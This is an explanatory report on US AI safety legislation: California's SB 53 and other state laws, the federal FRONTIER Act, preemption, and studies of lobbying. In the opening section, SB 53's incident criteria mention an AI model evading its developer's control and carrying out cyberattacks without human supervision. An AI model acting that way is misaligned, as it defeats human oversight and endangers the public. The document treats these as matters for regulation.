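# How safety laws for advanced AI are passed or defeated: votes, lobbying and the record of earlier industries

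## What would a mandatory AI safety law require, and who can stop one?

An AI safety law requires the companies that build the most capable AI systems to guard against severe harm, and it lets a court or an official penalise those that do not. Other laws deal with problems such as biased hiring software and lost jobs. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

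Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, and the European Union's AI Act addresses similar issues. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law as of early December 2026.

### Which companies a law covers

Lawmakers have to pick out dangerous models before anyone knows how dangerous they are, and most use a numerical threshold to do it. California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the output of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, at about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about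 a year to perform 10^26 operations.

Laws count the operations used in training because models that take more computing power to train tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. A company can estimate the figure before training begins, and an outsider such as the firm renting out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because computing power costs money, most small firms fall below the threshold without needing an exemption. Heim and Koessler still want the number used only as a first filter, with precautions based on tests of the model itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that computing power is such a rough proxy for risk that it should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

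The biggest gap is that a model's abilities depend on more than its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier-level model while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more computing power than would otherwise be optimal when the model answers. SB 53 closes some of this gap by counting operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further training after the main run. Heim and Koessler thought that unnecessary, since such work usually took around 1% of the main run's compute. But that was in 2024, and a rule that ignored later training would encourage developers to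 shift more of their compute to it.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. First, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a run of exactly 10^26 operations would go from being the largest in the world to a sixteenth the size of the largest in two years, and the law would cover companies well behind the frontier. Second, better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold. California requires a yearly review of its definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading federal bill, would let a regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, which addresses only the first problem.

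Revenue thresholds exist to spare small companies. California puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. That test misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending, defining a "large" developer as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. A lab with no sales would still fall outside that tier. Smaller frontier developers have some duties in California, such as reporting incidents, but the civil penalty clause names only the large ones.

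### The duties, from lightest to heaviest

Seven duties keep coming back in AI safety bills. The ranking is rough, because a duty that costs one company nothing may ruin another.

The lightest requirement is to publish a safety framework, a written plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer must also follow the plan, but no official has to approve it. According to the Legislature, the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, which helps explain why this duty is the easiest to enact.

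A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California counts the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act would count the theft itself.

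Whistleblower protection bars a company from punishing or silencing employees who report danger. California's version covers staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks. Once a worker shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. New York's law has no such provision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

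Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, every year from January 2028. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass. The FRONTIER Act would set a tougher test for the very largest developers, with government-licensed organisations judging whether their precautions are adequate. It defines adequate as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, though there is no agreed way to compare the two.

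Liability lets the people harmed sue for damages, so a company that avoids causing harm, through care or luck, pays nothing, while an unlucky one could owe a great deal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue developers. SB 53 creates no such right, but it penalizes developers for breaking its duties, whether or not anyone was hurt.

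The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

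Licensing is the strictest requirement because the company must show that a model is safe enough before training or releasing it, whereas under a halting power the government must show that the model is dangerous. None of the three state laws requires a license. The closest proposals in Congress are bans that would lift once safeguards exist, such as a bill Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce against models that can improve themselves without human help.

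### Rules and promises

Companies have promised many of these things without a law. A promise differs from a rule in who can enforce it and who can withdraw it.

In July 2023 the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* recorded safety pledges by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 six companies signed a newer accord with the Trump administration. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires them. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The advantage of a voluntary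 commitment is speed, but no official can fine a company for missing a deadline, and any signatory can leave when it chooses.

Under California's mandatory rule, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, and only lawmakers or the courts can remove the duty. Each penalty is small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the clause covers, though penalties for several violations would add up.

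SB 53 is partly a hybrid, however. The company writes its own safety framework, and the state can punish the company for breaking it. But the company may also rewrite the framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would narrow that freedom by having a regulator set minimum requirements.

### The path of a bill

A state senator's bill might require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and pay for a yearly audit. It goes first to a policy committee, whose chair typically decides whether to hear it. A spending committee often takes it next, because enforcement costs money, and then the whole Senate votes. The other chamber repeats the committee stages and the floor vote. If it changes the text, the Senate has to vote again. California's SB 53 passed this last vote 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The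 governor then signs or vetoes the bill. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, in 2024. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber in California and most other states.

Each of these stages is a veto point, a place where one person or body can stop the bill. Some veto points are outside the formal legislative process. In Utah, a frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

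Congress has the same stages, plus a harder one in the Senate. The House can send a bill to several committees; LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that bill going to two on the day it was introduced in July 2026, with no further action by early September. If the imaginary bill got through committee and won a House majority, senators could still filibuster it, which means blocking it by refusing to end debate. Ending debate, or cloture, normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can stop a bill that 59 support. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes that most bills face at least two possible filibusters, one on whether to take up the bill and another on the bill itself. From January 2027 the Democrats will hold 56 seats, according to Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, and will need at least four Republicans for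 most legislation. Budget reconciliation avoids the 60-vote rule, but only for taxing and spending, so it could not be used for a duty to report incidents.

The president can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Henderson 2026, *Senate Supermajority Explained*). In the new Congress, Democrats have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which leaves them about 31 representatives and 11 senators short.

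A bill must pass every stage to become law, so opponents can defeat it by winning at any one of them. Suppose the state bill faces eight stages (two committees and a floor vote in each chamber, the second Senate vote, the governor) and has an 80% chance at each. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is about 17%. An opponent who puts all their effort into one friendly committee chair and cuts the chance at that stage to 20% lowers the total to about 4%. Real stages are not independent, since a bill that passes one committee easily will probably do well in the next. The true odds are therefore better than this, but opponents still need to win at only one stage.

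Most bills die without a vote because members introduce far more of them than committees have time to hear. A bill therefore fails unless somebody with power over the calendar wants it to move. A chair can decline to schedule a popular bill without giving a reason, and colleagues who dislike the bill never have to go on record against it. When the session ends, the bill lapses. The only available figure on how many AI bills become law comes from an industry body, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, roughly one in nine. The count covers AI bills of every kind and does not separate those that lost a vote from those that never had one.

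All this favours whoever prefers the current law, and that is not always industry. Three states now have safety laws, so a company that wants Congress to override them also needs the support of 60 senators.

### When federal law overrides state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones.

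Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while State A allows three days and State B allows 30. If Congress sets a ceiling and bars states from regulating the subject, the federal law overrides both state rules and the deadline is 15 days everywhere. Under floor preemption, the federal law overrides only State B's rule, so a developer must report within three days in State A and within 15 elsewhere.

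Congress could also override state laws without replacing them. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have done this, but the Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. An override doesn't always have to be explicit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains that a state law can also be invalid because it interferes with a regulatory ceiling that Congress meant to set. How far the president can act alone is disputed. The attempts of the past year have relied on an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, arguing that none of these can displace a state's statute.

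Supporters of a ceiling argue that a company should not have to follow fifty rulebooks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said conflicting state rules weigh most on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. That argument is weaker for frontier laws, whose thresholds exclude small businesses. The Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, countered that states can try different approaches and react faster than Congress, and called a proposed three-year freeze on state rules "a lifetime in AI".

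A federal floor lets states keep experimenting, but it also leaves companies with much of the patchwork of state laws. If a state requires a yearly audit by any competent firm, and federal law requires one every two years by a government-licensed firm, courts would have to decide which protects the public better. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have been moving from a broad override of state laws towards a floor, and how they word the test for comparing state and federal rules will decide how much of the California, New York and Illinois laws survives.

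## Who lobbies on AI safety law, and how do they do it?

Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers or officials to influence what the law says, along with the work that supports that contact. More than 550 organisations lobbied the US federal government on AI in the first half of 2024, up from 460 in 2023, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, which uses data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in US politics. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,500 lobbyists working on AI issues by early 2026, over a quarter of the federal total. That count includes anyone who had reported work on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, so many of them may never have dealt with a safety bill.

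### Who takes part

The largest technology companies have the most lobbyists. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics, counted 111 for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and 86 for Meta in the second quarter of 2026. Frontier AI bills are one of many subjects these companies lobby on, along with trade, taxes and privacy.

Rules on frontier models regulate the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist in 2023, and Anthropic started lobbying the same year, spending $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Nvidia, which designs the chips most developers train on, has its largest stake in export controls, which have cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

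Venture capital firms lobby to protect the startups they invest in. Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen advises President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Trade associations lobby for their member companies, and some oppose the AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, paid lobbyists over $1 million in 2025, mostly to defend copyright.

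Safety nonprofits, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, push for binding rules. A few wealthy donors supply much of the money in this field. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Critics cite these ties to question the safety groups' independence.

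Industry insiders work on both sides. Executives and investors usually speak for their company, backed by its lobbyists and budget. Current and former employees sometimes speak against it. They know things outsiders do not, but they have little money and may be risking their careers.

### Registered lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies and lobbying firms to file a report every quarter. Each report gives a total dollar amount, the subjects discussed, the names of the lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The table shows the amounts four companies reported, in millions of dollars.

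| Company | Earlier quarter | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 5.8 (Q3 2025) | almost 6 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 0.16 (2024 average) | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 0.36 (Q1 2025) | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 (Q1 2025) | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Meta spent more on lobbying than any other Big Tech company in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), but it spent almost the same a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). The growth has come from the newer companies. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*). Fortune (2026) gives the early-2025 figures for the two labs, and Infobae gives the latest figures for both labs and Nvidia.

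*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined third-quarter spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reported under a definition in the tax code and the other two under the definition in the lobbying act. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, since the tax definition can include lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public. But they cannot explain why adding up the same three numbers would give $1.7 million more.

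A likelier explanation is that POGO added the income reported by outside lobbying firms to the companies' own totals, which must already include those fees. Nvidia's 2025 figures fit this explanation. Infobae's article on the POGO analysis gives $6 million, about $1 million above the usual figure of $4.9 million, and Bloomberg Government's comparison of Nvidia with the recording industry suggests that Nvidia paid outside firms about $1 million. If so, POGO counted some money twice and $5.79 million is the better total. Spending has risen sharply on either count. By POGO's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

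Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year before. The total leaves out lobbyists on companies' own payrolls, but it includes a client's whole fee even when AI was only one of several subjects, and the search terms also covered robotics, "big data" and driverless cars. It could therefore be much too low or much too high as a measure of all AI lobbying.

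Little of this money was clearly spent on safety law. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's listed subjects included AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, chip exports, and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). OpenAI's list was closer to frontier regulation and included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

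### What disclosure leaves out

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that companies' lobbying filings list subjects without revealing support or opposition. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws, OpenAI and Google supported the idea and Anthropic opposed it, the Washington Examiner reported, yet all three could have described their lobbying in the same words. Spending totals therefore cannot settle how much money is on each side. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but POGO's article notes that some companies favour more oversight.

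A company also does not have to divide its spending by bill. Anthropic's $2.11 million covered every subject on its list, so an outsider cannot work out how much of it, if any, was spent on the FRONTIER Act.

Some influence never appears in lobbying disclosure reports. A person generally counts as a lobbyist for a client only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying, so advisers who do less can stay unregistered. Bloomberg Government found that one AI defence company, TurbineOne, works on its messaging with a large lobbying firm that has not registered to lobby for it, so the fees are not public. The disclosure law does not cover advertising either. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Build American AI, an industry-backed group, announced a $10 million campaign for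 federal preemption of state AI laws. Election spending follows separate rules. By September 2026, AI companies and executives had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

The federal act also doesn't cover lobbying of state governments, although every frontier safety law in the United States so far is a state law. Each state has its own disclosure system, and the data are difficult to combine because states require different information.

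Nonprofits that lobby Congress have to register like anyone else, but much of their work does not legally count as lobbying. They publish research, brief journalists and pay for fellowships that place AI specialists in government offices. Most can also keep their donors' names private. As a result, the public cannot see part of the influence of both the safety movement and industry.

### Draft text, trade-group letters and former officials

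Congressional staff cover many subjects and rarely have time to learn one as technical as model evaluation, so a lobbyist who sends usable wording saves them work. A few words can change a bill substantially. California's law, for example, requires companies to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to injury, which excludes most conceivable thefts. Companies also supply whole bills, as Anthropic did in Congress in 2026. Sponsors do not have to disclose who drafted a clause, so most claims that a company wrote part of a law depend on a leak or on a comparison of the company's proposal with the final text.

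Trade associations send letters to committee members before a vote, usually listing objections and requested amendments. This lets a company oppose a popular bill without signing anything itself. cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* examined lobbying disclosures on AI and found that industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance lobbied consistently on safety, export controls and copyright. It also found that large technology companies dominate the information reaching congressional staff through sheer volume.

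Companies also hire former government officials. OpenAI's outside lobbyists in 2024 included Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator. The law firm DLA Piper, which also represents OpenAI, employs another former senator, Richard Burr, and the founding director of the Senate's AI caucus, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Former officials know how a committee works and who in an office makes the decision, and their old colleagues are likely to return their calls. They also have expertise, so it is hard to tell how much a client is paying for access and how much for knowledge.

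### Testimony

Committees choose their own witnesses, so an invitation to testify is a form of access. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages of about three lines from their testimony by theme.

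Industry witnesses and senators alike repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are defending national values against China. Leach argues that together these ideas made strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic, and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. One claim about AI's benefits became more certain when a senator repeated it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

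The evidence that industry planted these ideas is weaker. Leach quotes both Nvidia executive William Dally and Senator Cory Booker describing AI as a genie out of the bottle, but Booker did so at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senators may have already held such beliefs or picked them up from the news. One researcher's coding of six hearings, with no comparison group, is not enough to show which explanation is right.

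Leach counts ten industry witnesses among sixteen participants, but 21 people testified. In the paper's list for the first five hearings, eight of the 17 witnesses are labelled only as industry. Two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, are labelled as both academic and industry, though Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Three of the eight ran small companies and testified at a hearing on election deepfakes. Industry was the largest group, but only a handful of the witnesses came from companies that a frontier safety law would cover.

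### Public comments

After Congress passes a law, federal agencies often write the detailed rules. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before it decides. Agencies also ask for comments while still gathering ideas. Some scholars of regulatory capture fear that companies use the comment process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check.

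Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of that theory. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then dropped mass-campaign duplicates and attachments under two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

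Businesses cited fewer sources than any group except individuals, about four in a comment of typical length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many at the same length. Businesses cited mostly websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies, and more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies making informal claims and associations making the legal case.

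Self-citation was common everywhere, although they had also expected companies to cite their own work more than others do, as earlier research on public health had found. Thirty-eight organisations of several types produced more than half of the self-citations. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities, though this comparison is based on only 117 business citations.

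These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with cited evidence, but they are weak evidence of how much influence companies have. A company describing its own model's behavior may have nothing to cite, and an official may still give its account more weight than a well-referenced comment from a university. Tran and colleagues note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

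### Open letters and employees who speak out

An open letter costs almost nothing, so it suits people who have credibility but no lobbyists. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published one calling on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two of its signatories, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified at the second of the Senate hearings. Blumenthal, who ran the subcommittee, said at that hearing that he did not think a pause would happen.

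Letters from staff carry weight because the signatories can describe what their employer does in private. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. Six signed anonymously. William Saunders, who signed by name, testified three months later at the sixth Senate hearing, on insiders' perspectives. The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell also testified.

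Insiders who speak out have weaknesses as witnesses. They may have quarrelled with their employer, they see only part of the company, and their knowledge goes out of date after they leave. Confidentiality agreements can stop them from giving details that others could check. SB 53 has since protected some whistleblowers, but an engineer outside the risk team who notices the same danger must look to other laws for protection.

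## Does lobbying change which laws pass?

Political scientists have studied the power of lobbying for decades, though rarely on AI. The best studies cover Congress between 1998 and 2013. They suggest that money and connections give a group access to key officials and that lobbying can change a close bill's odds of passing, but that the richer side wins only about half the time.

### Who has a reason to organise

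The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake will out-organise large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $50 million each and would be worth $2 to each of 300 million people. The total benefit would be $600 million and the total cost $250 million, so the country would be $350 million better off.

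Now suppose a $10 million campaign could defeat the rule. Any one of the five companies would gain by paying for the whole campaign, since it would spend $10 million to save $50 million. If they share the cost, each pays $2 million, and in a group of five everyone notices who hasn't paid. A $10 million campaign to save the rule would cost the public about three cents per person. But no single person's three cents affects the outcome, and people who give nothing still get their $2 if the rule survives. Even reading about the rule would take more than $2 worth of most people's time. So almost nobody contributes, and the companies defeat a rule whose benefits are more than twice its costs.

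Economists call this free riding. Olson thought large groups overcome it mainly by requiring contributions, such as union dues, or by offering members benefits that outsiders can't get, such as cheap insurance. A safety campaign can do neither, and a safer AI model benefits people whether or not they contributed to the campaign.

Olson's argument is too strong. If it fully explained lobbying, the safety nonprofits that lobby on AI would hardly exist. A few rich donors pay for much of their work, and they don't give away millions to get a $2 benefit. Companies don't always act together either, since a rule that costs one firm $50 million may cost its rivals more. And the benefit of an AI safety law is a lower chance of disaster, which some people may not value at all and others may rank above every other political issue.

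### Four kinds of regulatory politics

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning by asking separately whether a policy's costs fall on few people or many, and whether its benefits go to few or many.

| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety standards |
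| Many | Few | Client politics | Licences that keep newcomers out of a trade |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Labour law, with unions against employers |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Social Security |

AI safety law mostly fits what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, in which a few bear the burden and many share the benefit. California places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, while everyone shares any gain in safety. Wilson found it remarkable that these laws pass, given Olson's argument that small groups organize more easily than large ones. In his view, such laws need a skilled "entrepreneur", such as a legislator or campaigner, who uses a scandal or disaster to make the public care. High revenue thresholds help the entrepreneur because small companies have little reason to object, but the few firms still covered are the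 ones best able to fight the law.

Wilson's scheme classifies a bill by how people perceive its costs and benefits, so a bill can change type without any change to its text. If developers persuade voters that safety rules will make every AI product more expensive, the costs look widespread and the politics become majoritarian. The benefits could also become more concentrated. Illinois's yearly audits will create a group of auditors whose income depends on the law and who have reason to defend it, which brings the law closer to interest-group politics. A federal law with light duties and a limit on how strict state rules can be might give most of the benefit to a few developers. That would be client politics, the pattern the economist George Stigler described when he argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own ends.

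### Help for allies, or payment for votes

Olson and Wilson explain who lobbies, but not what lobbyists do in a legislator's office. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, listed several facts that are hard to reconcile with the common assumption that lobbyists buy votes with campaign money. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, whose votes they don't need to buy. The median contribution from a political action committee was well under $1,000. One careful study they cite found that farm groups won votes by raising their contributions by only $180 during the 1985 farm bill and $130 during the 1990 one. Legislators' offices also regularly ask for help from think tanks and charities that have no campaign money to give. And a bargain over votes would be hard to enforce, since either side could take its benefit and break its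 promise.

Hall and Deardorff's alternative is based on legislators' offices being short of staff time. A lobbyist, who works on only one or two issues, supplies analysis, drafts speeches and counts likely votes for a legislator who already shares the lobbyist's goal. They call this help a subsidy and compare it to a matching grant.

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends ten of them on AI. If a lobbyist does ten hours of AI work for the office, the staff may cut their own AI work to one hour and spend the other nine on housing or defence. But lobbyists mostly have to work through the staff, for example on an amendment that only the legislator can introduce. If the lobbyist matches each hour the staff spend on AI, each staff hour produces two hours of work, and the office may raise its own share to 15 hours. The office then gets 30 hours of AI work instead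 of ten and spends five fewer hours on other issues, though nobody has changed their mind or taken a bribe.

Unlike the vote-buying account, this one predicts that a company trying to stop a safety bill would mainly help the bill's existing critics, above all those who control a committee's agenda, and spend little effort on its supporters or undecided members. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to target undecided legislators only when the legislator has no strong view, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. Safety nonprofits can use the same method, because it takes expertise rather than campaign money. Hall and Miler (2021) extend the idea to what happens after a law passes, when lobbyists help sympathetic legislators challenge an agency's decisions.

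The subsidy account reflects better on individual legislators, who can honestly say that lobbyists only provided information, but worse on the system, because causes that can afford lobbyists get more of the legislature's working time.

### What donors and former staff can get

Hall and Deardorff suspected that contributions mostly help lobbyists get a hearing. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this on real congressional offices in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action sought support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 House members from one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill, asking each to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar legislators and randomly chose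 one office in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as political donors. The other two received the same email, except that it called the visitors concerned constituents.

The member of Congress or the chief of staff took the meeting in 12.5% of the offices that heard about donors and 2.4% of the others. With the next rank of senior staff included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Chance alone would produce gaps this large less than one time in a hundred. The numbers behind the first comparison are small, though, at 8 offices out of 64 against 3 out of 127, so the true advantage could be well above or below fivefold. The word "donors" made little difference to whether an office offered any meeting at all, which 48% did for donors and 43% for constituents. (The article's text gives 52% and 57%, but its table lists those as the offices that gave no meeting.)

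The email did not say who had received the donations, so the effect did not depend on a past gift to that legislator. A large donor who knows the legislator personally probably gets meetings even more easily. But Kalla and Broockman measured whether people got meetings, not whether laws passed. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

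Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the access that former officials sell from their knowledge. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator loses a contact in power but still knows as much about policy and procedure. They tracked the revenue of former congressional staff at lobbying firms from 1998 to 2008, and compared those whose old boss left office with those from the same party and chamber whose old boss stayed.

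Eighty-eight lobbyists lost a senator this way, and their contract revenue fell by an average of 24%. Their median revenue had been $760,000 a year, so a typical lobbyist lost about $182,000 a year. Revenue did not decline before the senator left. It dropped within six months of the departure and was still down by about 20% three years later. The loss was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator had sat on Appropriations. Losing a legislator who sat on none of the main money committees made no measurable difference.

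Clients who hire former staff are therefore paying partly for access. This counts against the theory that lobbyists sell only expertise, although an office may also be more willing to use help from someone it trusts. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that this is not direct evidence that clients get the laws they want. Clients' willingness to pay suggests that they expect something in return, but they may be wrong.

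### Does the richer side win?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) followed 98 federal issues from 1999 to 2002 for about four years each. Most research on lobbying begins with a famous fight, which is likely to make lobbying look dramatic. To get a fair sample, the researchers drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. The issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and identified 214 competing sides with 2,221 major participants.

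Policy changed on only 41% of the issues. The side with more resources got its way between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource measured, and none of these rates differed significantly from 50%. Among individual groups, business wealth and the hiring of recent officials were associated with slightly more success, but no correlation reached 0.10, so none explained even 1% of the variation in outcomes. According to the publisher's summary on Chicago Reference, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

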